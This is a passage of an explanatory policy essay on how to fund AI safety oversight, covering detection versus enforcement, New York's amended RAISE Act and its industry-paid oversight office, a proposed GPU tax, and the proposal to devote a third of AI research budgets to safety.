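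That limit matters most when response is the weak step. If detection is 0.8 and response is 0.2 because nobody can force a company to act, a donor who raises detection to 0.9 increases the chance of preventing the harm by only 0.02. If a legislature passed a law that raised response to 0.6, that chance would triple from 0.16 to 0.48 with no extra testing. A donor might therefore pay for lawyers to draft the law instead of for more testers.

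The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a law of this kind in July 2026. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the institute wants a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for their release and intervene when they cause harm. The institute praised AISI's technical work but found it disconnected from regulatory action. Its proposal would cost money, but it would also make AISI's existing funding more effective.

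### Who should pay?

AI companies profit from their models while other people bear much of the risk, so there is a good argument for making the companies pay for some of the protection. Britain's Commons science committee suggested in 2024 that the next government consider a one-off or recurring industry levy to help fund regulators, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024).

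New York has gone further with its amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or more must pay a share of the running costs of a new oversight office. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which has enforced cyber security rules for almost a decade. The office can write rules, and developers must report serious safety incidents to it within 72 hours. Fines start at $1 million and can reach $3 million for repeated violations. In November, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration for large developers had opened.

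This arrangement gives AI specialists the legal powers of an established agency, and industry pays for it. The cost to each company should be small. If the office cost $14 million a year and seven developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million, or at most 0.4% of its revenue. But because so few companies pay, each has a strong reason to lobby for a smaller budget, so legislators should set the budget without negotiating it with them. The federal government may also challenge the law. DWT notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to contest state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

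Jones raises the possibility of a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI, to fund safety research. He told Gilson that each developer has a reason to keep racing, because slowing down alone would not stop the others. A chip tax would apply to all of them and slightly discourage the race. It would also fall on universities and hospitals that use the same chips for harmless work, unless the government refunded them.

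The case for charging AI developers is strongest when the money pays for testing their models and investigating their incidents. Companies that sell AI for hospitals or cars could pay fees to the regulators of those sectors. A levy or a chip tax is not an obvious way to pay for hospital backups or disease laboratories, because much of the harm these prevent is unrelated to AI.

Bengio and colleagues went further in 2023, and again in *Science* in 2024, when they called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. This money would pay for work on making models reliable, testing them and defending society against misuse. It would not pay for inspectors, although Bengio and colleagues also want government institutions to have far more money and staff.

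The proposal to spend a third of AI research budgets on safety includes no calculation for choosing a third rather than a tenth or a half. A company that spends $9 billion a year on AI research would have to spend $3 billion on safety. If its safety budget were $100 million now, it could hardly spend thirty times as much effectively within a year. Raising the share in steps would give it time to train people. The target is more useful as a correction to the present imbalance than as an estimate of the best amount.

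The company would also have to take the money from something else it does, and Gan's model compares two options. Taking computing power from customers leaves the development of new models on schedule. Taking it from research that makes models more capable slows development, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. Which option harms customers less depends mainly on how much computing power they would receive once development ended. One leading developer's 2026 accounts showed that at least 73% of its computing spending went to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, taking computing power from capability research harms customers less in the model.

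Companies could also appear to meet a target by changing what they count as safety research, since some of it, like training from human feedback, also makes models easier to sell. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capability research. To enforce the one-third target, a legislature would therefore have to pay for auditors who understand the research well enough to classify it.
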